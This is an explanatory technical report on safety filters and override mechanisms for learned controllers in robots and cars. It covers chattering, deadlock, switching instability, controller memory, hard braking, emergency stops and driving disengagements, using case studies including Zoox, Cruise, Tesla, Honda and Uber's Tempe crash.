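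A filter can chatter very little and still fail to keep the machine safe. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports the total variation of the input, which is the sum of all its changes from one step to the next. Its filter builds smoothing into the barrier function, which cut total variation by over 99% compared with another filter while every run stayed safe. Smoothing the command outside the barrier function reduced total variation to exactly zero but also removed the filter's influence on the machine, and every run was unsafe.

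### How fast corrections undermine the guarantee

A predictive filter's guarantee depends on a limit on its model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set that limit by moving the machine around, comparing its actual state with the model's prediction at each step, and taking the largest error. The limit is trustworthy for similar movements, but it may not hold for the much faster changes that chattering can produce.

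Suppose a motor takes 50 milliseconds to respond to a command, and engineers fit their model to slow movements. The delay hardly matters when commands change once a second. At ten reversals a second, the delay takes up half of every step, so the machine is regularly not where the model predicts. If the error exceeds the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies, and the machine can cross the boundary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn of this danger but did not observe it. Their model of the drone was uncertain enough that the filters kept the drone well away from the limits.

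CBF filters have a further problem, because the theory assumes that they correct the action continuously, while a computer holds each action for a whole time step. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, show how this can switch a filter off exactly where the machine needs it. Take a cart at position p with velocity v, where the action u is its acceleration, and use the barrier function

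h = 1 − p² − 2v²

The rate of change of h is ḣ = −2pv − 4vu. When the cart is at rest, v = 0, so ḣ = 0 whatever u is. The barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) then holds for every action, so the filter allows them all.

If the cart starts at rest on the boundary, at p = −1, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, any push to the left takes it out of the safe set within one step. Any push to the right stronger than about 0.5 does the same, because the cart then moves too fast for its position. In continuous time the filter would activate as soon as the cart began to move, but here the push lasts for the whole step. The filter then activates, drives the cart back towards rest, and switches off again.

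This is a common problem. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig prove that such states exist for any bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, if the action always affects the motion in the same way. Running the filter faster doesn't reliably fix the problem. In their simulation, the filter chattered and the cart left the safe set even at 10,000 updates a second. They fixed this by combining two barrier functions, one inactive only at a velocity of −1.27 and the other only at 1.33. The cart can't reach either velocity inside the safe set, so both functions always restrict the action.

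The same laboratory had already produced the fault on a real drone. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, used a controller that commanded 5% of the drone's weight less thrust than it needed to hover. The filter was supposed to stop the drone from sinking to the floor. Instead, the thrust jumped between 14% of the drone's weight below hovering thrust and 37% above it, and the drone left the safe set. At its lowest, the filter's thrust was less than the controller had commanded, which increased the drone's downward acceleration.

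They tried three remedies. Switching to a backup action near the problem states shrank the jumps to between 0.16% below and 2% above, and the drone stayed safe. Rotating the safe set so that the drone settled away from those states removed the chattering. Replacing the curved boundary with five straight ones also removed it, but excluded a large part of the original safe set.

### Getting stuck

The cart that stopped at 1.00 metre is safe, but it will never reach its target. Engineers call this a deadlock. The filter has created an unwanted equilibrium, a state where the executed action keeps the machine in place although its goal is elsewhere. The equilibrium is stable if the machine returns to it after a small push.

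Whether the robot gets stuck depends on the shape of the obstacle. Suppose a robot always proposes to drive straight towards its goal, and a wide flat wall stands in the way. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the movement that points into it. The rest carries the robot along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where it stops. If someone nudges the robot sideways, it slides back, so this equilibrium is stable. With a round post in place of the wall, the robot also stops if it arrives exactly in line with the goal. But if it is even slightly to one side, the remaining movement carries it round the post and on to the goal, so this equilibrium is unstable and rarely traps the robot.

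*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* notes that when the safe area has a hole in it, such as the space around a post, one unstable resting point is the best that a design can achieve. The practical aim is therefore to get rid of the stable ones. The method tunes the controller and the filter together. It simulates many runs, scores each by how far the machine stays from its target, and adjusts three things:

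- the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error
- the slope of α, which sets how late the filter acts
- the weights in the filter's distance between actions, which set the direction in which it pushes

A filter with suitable weights can push the robot along a wall as well as away from it, which moves or removes the resting point. In simulated obstacle courses, tuning the weights eliminated stable unwanted equilibria and kept the robot safe. However, the method applies only to linear systems with linear controllers. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026), which works out where the unwanted equilibria lie, has the same restriction. A neural network has no short list of gains to analyse in this way.

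More complicated systems can instead detect a deadlock when it happens. *FORMULA* (2026), a controller for teams of robots, declares a deadlock when the safety terms dominate a robot's decision and its speed is close to zero. It then shifts the robot's target position without changing the filter, and stops intervening when the conflict eases. Such a detector can confuse a stuck robot with one that is sensibly waiting for something to pass.

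Robots can also block each other, as when two meet at a doorway and each one's filter makes it wait for the other to move. Fixed priorities solve this, but then the same robot always gives way. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) use a table of numbers to set how much each robot yields to each of the others. They prove which tables and controllers rule out deadlock, and in simulation the robots coordinated even when some failed. Because the robots' braking is limited, the method needs a somewhat larger safety margin.

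### When the backup should let go

A smallest-correction filter returns control gradually, as its corrections shrink to nothing. A backup controller that takes over completely needs a rule for when to return control. In the original Simplex design it never did, which avoids oscillation but ends the task. The version that Cao and colleagues use for comparison takes over and returns control at the same threshold, so control can switch back and forth there if the policy keeps heading for the boundary.

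Hysteresis uses two thresholds, so that the backup takes over at one margin and returns control only at a larger one. The cart that reversed until it was below 0.80 metres followed such a rule. A minimum holding time, or dwell time, has a similar effect because it keeps each controller in charge for at least a set period.

A minimum holding time can be safe only when it keeps the override in control, not the learned policy. Suppose the cart's policy gets control back at 0.75 metres and must keep it for at least 0.6 seconds. In that time, the cart takes six steps and reaches 1.05 metres, past the limit, while the override is not allowed to act. Kaynama and colleagues considered dwell times for their own controller and rejected them because they would not have kept it safe. A delay should therefore apply only to returning control to the policy, and only if the backup can keep the machine safe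 for that long.

They blended the two controllers instead, much as the F-16 override does. The backup's action gets a weight β, which is zero well inside the safe set and reaches 1 at the boundary:

executed action = (1 − β) × policy's action + β × backup's action

The executed action then no longer jumps at takeover. Kaynama and colleagues call this a heuristic for reducing the switching. Cao and colleagues use a similar blend and let the policy learn how late the blending should start.

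Blending removes the jump between the policy and the backup, but the two can still work against each other. If the cart's blend starts at 0.80 metres and is complete at 1.00, the policy's step forward and the backup's step back cancel out at 0.90, so the cart settles 10 centimetres short of the limit. A blend can therefore turn an oscillation into a deadlock when the policy's target is out of bounds. If the target is within bounds, a smoother correction can help a lot. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared smooth corrections with hard switching for a robot arm guided by camera images. The real arm finished its task safely in 80% of runs with smooth corrections, up from 38% with hard switching.

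The release rule can decide whether a machine ever finishes its task. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot that had to travel along a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it again and again, at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall, and the backup controller drove the robot there. They compared three filters:

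- Model predictive shielding lets the policy drive only if the backup could still bring the robot to safety after one more update, here 0.1 seconds.
- A backup CBF makes the smallest correction that keeps a safe retreat available at all times.
- A method called gatekeeper simulates many possible switching times, up to 10 seconds ahead, and lets the policy drive if any of them is safe.

With shielding and the backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it retreated once, came out after the obstacle had passed, and reached the goal. The policy's action went through unchanged 55% of the time with shielding, 29% with the backup CBF, and 88% with gatekeeper.

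The first two filters checked whether the robot could retreat almost immediately, even when carrying on would have been safer. In a simulated motorway test, both made a car change lanes although its own lane was clear, while gatekeeper never intervened. But gatekeeper has to predict much further ahead. In the hallway it relied on a forecast of up to 22 seconds, 10 for the policy and 12 for the backup. The simulated obstacle moved predictably, unlike people in a crowded corridor. The policies were also simple hand-written controllers. Simulating a neural network for that long adds the risk that small errors in the simulation lead the network to output actions it wouldn't output in reality.

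### Two stable controllers can be unstable together

Switching between the policy and the backup may not bring the machine safely to rest, even if each would do so alone. For example, the machine's error might circle around zero. Under the policy, the error doubles in the first and third quarters of each circle and halves in the second and fourth, while friction removes 10% in every quarter. After one circle, 0.9⁴ or about 66% of the error is left, so the policy is stable. The backup halves the error in the first and third quarters and doubles it in the second and fourth, with the same friction, so it is stable too.

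Now suppose the override switches controllers after every quarter circle, so that each controller is always active when it doubles the error. After one circle the error has grown by a factor of (2 × 0.9)⁴, or more than ten. An override can repeat this pattern on every circle because it switches according to the machine's state. Random switching would seldom produce it.

*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) explains a known case of this kind, in which two masses are joined by a flexible link. The system is stable if the filter stays on or stays off, but the error grows without limit as the filter keeps switching between the two.

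One way to rule this out is to find a single energy-like quantity that decreases under both controllers, so that the error can't build up whatever the timing of the switches. Lawan and colleagues give an exact test for whether a quadratic quantity of this kind exists. The test applies to linear systems with a single linear limit, where the limited quantity and its rates of change describe the whole state, such as a motor-driven cart with a limit on its position. Let p be the characteristic polynomial of the controlled system without the filter, and φ the polynomial (s + α₁)(s + α₂)… built from the barrier's settings. The real part of p(iω)/φ(iω) must stay above the same positive number at every frequency ω.

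For the cart, write p(s) = s² + as + b and φ(s) = s² + cs + d. Here a and c measure damping, and b and d measure stiffness, or how hard the system pulls back towards its resting point. Multiplying out the fraction reduces the test to

ac > (√b − √d)²

The two modes may therefore differ in stiffness only if there is enough damping. With b = 100, d = 1 and a = c = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 81, so the test fails. The cart may still stay under control, but this test can't guarantee it.

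Lawan and colleagues also show how to choose a controller that matches the filter exactly, so the filter never has to act, but a fast barrier then needs an aggressive controller. For a system with four state variables, doubling the barrier's speed multiplies the largest gains by about sixteen. None of this carries over directly to a neural network, which has no characteristic polynomial. Engineers could apply the test to an approximation of the network near one operating point, but the result would hold only near that point.

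### Memory that goes out of date

Many controllers keep internal state from one step to the next. While an override is active, that state can stop matching what the machine is doing.

The classic example is an integral term, which adds up past errors so that a controller pushes harder when an error persists. Suppose a cart's speed command is its distance from the target plus 0.1 times the sum of that distance over time. The target is at 1.20 metres, but a filter holds the cart at 1.00. The error stays at 0.2 metres, so after 10 seconds the integral has reached 2.0 and adds 0.2 metres per second to the command. Then an operator moves the target back to 0.90. The error is now −0.1, but the command is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the controller still pushes forward. The integral takes another 10 seconds to fall far enough for the cart to start moving back.

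Control engineers call this integrator windup. A simple remedy is to freeze the integral while the override is acting. Another is to correct it continuously by the difference between the executed and the proposed action:

rate of change of integral = error + k × (executed action − proposed action)

In the example, with k = 1 second, the two terms cancel while the filter holds the cart. The integral stays at zero, and the cart backs away as soon as the target moves.

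A related technique, bumpless transfer, is used when the backup takes over completely. It keeps adjusting the idle controller's memory so that the controller's output matches the action being executed. When control returns to it, the controller's first command continues the current motion, without a jolt that might trigger the override again.

Learned policies have their own kinds of memory. Action chunks are the easiest to handle, because the system can discard the commands planned before the takeover and request new ones. Recurrent networks are harder. They carry a hidden state from step to step, a list of numbers whose meaning depends on training, so an engineer can't work out which state would match the backup's current action, as bumpless transfer requires. Resetting the state to zero may erase something useful, such as an estimate of how heavy the robot's load is. Letting it update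 during the takeover fills it with movements the policy didn't choose, which may be unfamiliar. A language model's context raises a similar difficulty after a refusal.

Some policies also take their own previous action as an input. If the filter changes an action but the input still holds the proposed one, the policy has a false record of what the robot did. Mohnot and colleagues gave their humanoid's policy the executed action instead, together with the latest correction and a history of the ten preceding steps. They also retrained it with the filter on, added information about nearby limits to its inputs, and penalised proposals that needed correcting. On the real robot, the new policy completed all ten reaching trials near the ball. An operator had to stop a baseline that had continued its training without these additions in five of ten trials. The trials tested all the changes together,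 so they don't show how much of the improvement came from giving the policy an accurate record of its actions.

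## Hard braking and emergency stops

When a robot starts to shake in a laboratory, an operator can usually end the trouble by pressing the stop button. But a car that stops suddenly on a busy road forces the driver behind to stop too, with less warning and perhaps too little room. A sudden stop can also throw off whatever a machine is carrying, and some machines fall over as soon as they lose power.

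### The physics of a sudden stop

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) with a gap of 20 metres between them, so the rear car is one second behind. The front car brakes to a stop. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes too. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, and the rear car also travels a distance vt during the reaction time t. To stop without hitting the front car, the rear car needs

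gap ≥ vt + v²/(2a_rear) − v²/(2a_front)

The harder the front car brakes, the less road it covers, and the harder the rear car has to brake.

| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's stopping distance (m) | Braking the rear car needs (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 29 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 22 | 16.4 |

Few ordinary cars can brake much harder than 9 metres per second squared, even on a dry road. The driver behind can therefore avoid a crash if the front car brakes at 5, but not if it brakes at 7. If both cars brake at 7, the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of 10.5 metres per second, or 38 kilometres per hour, because the front car has been slowing for 1.5 seconds longer. A gap of 30 metres would have been just enough to prevent the crash.

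A safety filter that monitors only the road ahead would record this as a success, since the front car hit nothing. If a child had run into the road, the hard stop might still have been the right choice. But a false trigger puts the people behind in the same danger without benefiting anyone.

A hard stop can also shift the load. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, friction can slow a loose crate on a truck by at most 0.4 × 9.8, or about 3.9 metres per second squared, and the crate slides forward if the truck brakes harder than that. If a crane's trolley moving at 1 metre per second stops instantly, a load hanging from it on a 5-metre cable swings about 70 centimetres past the trolley. A gentler stop reduces both the sliding and the swing but takes more distance.

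### Zoox and Cruise

Zoox, a self-driving car company that Amazon owns, had two rear-end crashes within five days in April 2024. In both, a motorcycle hit a Toyota Highlander that was driving itself with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, the motorcyclist was speeding up behind the car, apparently to overtake, when the car braked hard for a cyclist alongside. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind the car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Zoox described the braking as unnecessarily hard in both cases in the chronology it filed with the regulator.

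The San Francisco crash shows a weakness of braking as a default response. When the threat comes from behind, braking closes the gap faster.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 10 May. According to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), both crashes happened in daylight and caused minor injuries. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had concluded that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Each collision involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

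Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 over hard braking. Reuters reporters Shepardson and Sophia described two situations that triggered it. In one, the traffic light has just turned green for the Zoox vehicle and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the other, a motorcyclist or cyclist is rapidly approaching from behind.

Zoox had installed the remedy, new software, well before the recall. It updated the test cars with safety drivers in July 2024 and had updated all the affected driverless vehicles by 7 November, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox reported that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024. It also told the regulator that in its preliminary view neither was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor.

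In these filings, neither Zoox nor NHTSA attributes the braking to a fixed rule or to a learned component. A wrongly predicted collision suggests a fault in the software that forecasts how other road users will move, but that software can be hand-coded or learned.

NHTSA had opened a similar case in December 2022 against Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. It began with three reports of rear-end crashes in which a Cruise car had braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. NHTSA then collected data on 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users (*Automated Driving System (ADS)*, NHTSA, 2024).

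That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total includes justified stops and the ratio isn't the crash rate of false braking. The figures also don't measure how many crashes the justified stops prevented.

Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its US vehicles in August 2024. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three ways in which the braking could arise:

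- The software mispredicted the path of someone following closely.
- The sensors became less precise because the follower was so near.
- The software reacted wrongly to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

These causes are more specific than those Zoox gave, but Cruise doesn't say whether any of them lay in a fixed rule or a learned component. Its updates changed perception, prediction and planning, so the fault may not have been confined to one component. Cruise made some of the updates in 2023 and others while its operations were paused after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian that October. According to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Unexpected Braking* (2024), Cruise's supervised test cars already had the new software at the time of the recall, and its driverless cars were to receive it before returning to service.

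Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had given the regulator data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that comparison is fair, the braking could still have been harmful, because a driver behind may find it harder to guess why a robotaxi is stopping than why a person is.

The two cases are good evidence that hard braking can injure people behind a car, but much weaker evidence about fixed overrides, because the driving software may have chosen to brake as part of its ordinary plan.

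### False braking in Tesla and Honda cars

NHTSA closed its investigation of false braking in Tesla cars without a recall on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA gathered reports on about 25,900 vehicles and identified no collisions.

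The worked example helps explain why. A car that slows by 15 miles per hour in two seconds decelerates at about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres in that time. Tesla drivers also typically cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, which a passenger in a driverless car can't do.

NHTSA distinguishes this braking from automatic emergency braking, a separate system that monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on and warns the driver when it acts. The false braking therefore came from the driving system, not from an emergency override above it. NHTSA does not attribute it to a rule or to a learned component. It notes that some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, so the new perception system may have contributed.

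Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. The updates may explain much of the decline, but complaints had also risen with publicity about the problem, so the decline is an imprecise measure of how well the updates worked. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

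Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, a form of automatic emergency braking, overrides a human driver rather than a learned controller. Some owners say it brakes when nothing is in the way. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The investigation covered about 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related.

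A second engineering analysis, covering about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, followed in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits, but many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them the braking was normal.

Honda and its dealers could be right that nothing was broken. A cautious braking threshold leads to false triggers even if every part works as designed, and the driver behind is in the same danger either way. In its documents on the Honda cases, NHTSA doesn't attribute the braking to any specific cause, such as a fixed rule or a learned component.

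A federal jury considered some of the Honda complaints in March 2026. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jurors rejected contract claims by owners in California and New York but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law. The verdict does not establish how often the system brakes when there is no hazard. The complaints also can't show whether the system makes driving more dangerous overall, because automatic emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes.

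### The delayed brake in Tempe

A company worried about false braking can make its system wait before braking, as Uber did in its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The times and speeds below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

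| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassified her as an unknown object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system planned to steer around an unknown object |
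| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system predicted a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the system began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a stationary object while she walked across the road. The system was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

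Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. The system then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

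After the delay, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because when the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Without the delay, the alarm and the gradual slowing would only have started a second earlier.

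The limit on how fast the braking could build up also mattered, because the brakes would need up to 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. If it had started braking immediately at the permitted rate, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. If the braking had also built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.

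The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB investigators learned of two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

Volvo simulated its own braking in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady speed, so the real result could have been worse. But emergency braking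 would have made a large difference with only a slightly earlier warning.

Uber's concern about false alarms had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let its system brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, changed the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at 25 miles per hour or less. That result doesn't show how often the new design would brake unnecessarily at 45 miles per hour, where a false stop is more dangerous.

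The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and could probably have avoided it or reduced its severity if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber for relying on her without guarding against the inattention that automation tends to produce. Unlike in the Zoox, Cruise, Tesla and Honda cases, investigators could identify fixed rules that determined the braking, and those rules kept the brakes off when braking was needed.

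### Emergency stops on robots

Industrial robots need emergency stops too, and an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories. An online guide, *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, describes them as follows:

- Category 0 cuts the motors' power immediately, and the joints coast until the brakes stop them.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and then cuts the power.
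- Category 2 slows the machine under control and keeps the power on, so that it holds its position and can resume.

A controlled stop needs a working controller, so engineers use Category 0 when the controller may be faulty, even though nothing will steer the machine while it coasts. Category 1 is the standard emergency stop for robot arms that work beside people, because the arm stays on its planned path as it slows. The braking filter that Römer and colleagues tested resembles Category 2, since the arm can resume after a stop.

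A Category 0 stop can also make a robot drop its load. If the stop cuts power to an electromagnet holding a steel part as well as to the arm, it can protect someone from the arm but injure someone below when the part falls. To avoid this, engineers can give the gripper a separate power supply or use a gripper that stays closed without power.

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright. *Beyond the Collision*, in the trade publication Machine Design, warns that a 150-pound humanoid that loses power will fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A rigid 1.7-metre pole that starts with a 5-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would fall differently because its joints would buckle, but someone next to it would still have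 very little time to step away.

A legged robot may need room to stop, even if it doesn't fall. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its four-legged RBQ robot advises users to allow about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. A person who steps into that space can still be hit after someone has pressed the stop button.

One remedy is a Category 1 stop in which the robot sits or kneels before the power goes off, but the robot then has to keep its balance on the way down. If the learned policy does the balancing, the emergency stop depends on the component whose failure it is supposed to guard against. A separate balancing controller avoids this dependence, but it is far more complicated than a switch that cuts the power, and engineers would have to verify it for a robot that might be climbing stairs or carrying a box.

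*Safety for Humanoid Robots*, from the motion-control company Synapticon, proposes a system of this kind. The system would actively stabilise the robot and limit its movement even if the main AI malfunctioned or the power failed, and it adds "fall zones", which extend the protected area around the robot. This is a vendor's proposal for its own product, so it is better evidence that the industry recognises the problem than that anyone has solved it.

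Fall zones work only if people stay out of them, which is difficult when the robot is meant to work closely with them. In a Tech Briefs interview about humanoid safety, Wise points out that existing mobile robots stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too near. Humanoids are meant to touch and handle things, so they can't stop every time someone approaches. Wise adds that existing standards do not cover humanoid safety.

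The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, which is now a committee draft. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, but only in industrial environments. A factory can mark a fall zone on the floor and train workers to stay out of it, but this would be much harder for a family with a humanoid in the kitchen.

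## Disengagement and fallback manoeuvres in driving

Engineers call the end of automated driving a disengagement. When it happens, the car is on a public road, often at speed, and a person or another program has to take over at once. A factory, by contrast, can keep people away from a stopped robot arm until an engineer restarts it.

### From trigger to recovery

Either the system or the driver can start a disengagement. The system does so when a self-check finds a fault, or when the car is about to encounter roads or weather that its designers did not allow for. The driver does so by braking or turning the wheel, usually because the car is making a mistake or seems about to.

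A driver who starts the disengagement has already seen a problem. If the system starts it, the driver may be looking elsewhere, so the car should warn the driver and keep driving until they respond. A driverless car needs an automatic fallback, typically a programmed manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, this is only a stable stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), and some other action might be safer.

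The car can also drift off course during the transfer. Suppose a car is rounding a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), and its steering returns to centre when the system shuts down. The car goes straight while the road curves away. After t seconds at speed v, it is off course by about v²t²/(2 × radius), which here is 0.4t² metres.

| Time until the driver steers (s) | Distance travelled (m) | Sideways drift (m) |
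|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 60 | 3.6 |

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 1.5 seconds. If the steering held its last angle instead, the car would stay in its lane longer.

Few people can respond that quickly without warning. A crash analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, allows someone already driving 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automation and found an average of just under three seconds. People holding a phone or another device took longer. These times run only until the driver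 first acts, before the car is back under steady control. On the bend, the driver still has to steer back into the lane without swerving out of the other side.

In October 2021, a test car belonging to the self-driving company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts NHTSA's finding that, through a rare combination of errors, a diagnostic check could treat a harmless rounding difference as a sign that the car's position was wrong, which switched the driving system off. The check was meant to catch a dangerous fault, but its false trigger left a moving car with nothing steering it. This is one of the clearest cases in driving of a fixed rule causing a crash. California later restored the company's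 permit on condition that it used safety drivers, but even an attentive driver might not have reacted in time to prevent this crash.

Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, has handed over even later. In 2022 NHTSA reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, when the driver could do almost nothing. The late handover probably didn't cause these crashes, because the cars were already heading for the obstacle. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of about eight seconds before impact. The larger failure was that neither the system nor the driver reacted during that time.

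Late handovers also affect crash statistics, because a count of crashes in which automation was active at impact would leave out those in which the system handed over control just before. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports therefore covers any system that was active within the 30 seconds before the crash.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report how many miles they drove in autonomous mode, how often they had to disengage it, and why. Companies had to report a disengagement if the technology detected a failure or if safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, they had to report cases where safety required someone to deactivate the system.

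In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied early reports in which companies recorded 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide how to drive. The companies wrote the descriptions of the disengagements themselves, so this percentage depends on how well they diagnosed their own cars.

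There were more than a hundred disengagements for every accident, so most takeovers did not end in a crash, but the reports can't show how many crashes the takeovers prevented. Suppose one company's drivers take over 100 times in 10,000 miles, and only one takeover prevents a crash. Another company's drivers take over ten times in the same distance, and five of those takeovers prevent crashes. The second company's cars would be more dangerous without a driver, although their disengagement rate is ten times lower.

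Companies could also lower their disengagement rates by testing on easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. The worst failures may produce no disengagement until it is too late to prevent a crash. In Tempe, Uber's operator took the wheel just before impact, which would count as one takeover, the same as when a driver brakes early as a precaution.

The reports also covered less and less of the driving, because the rule did not apply to cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. Companies logged about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

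In rules adopted on 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped its requirement that companies report disengagements. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report their total mileage, system failures, hard braking in test cars, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane.

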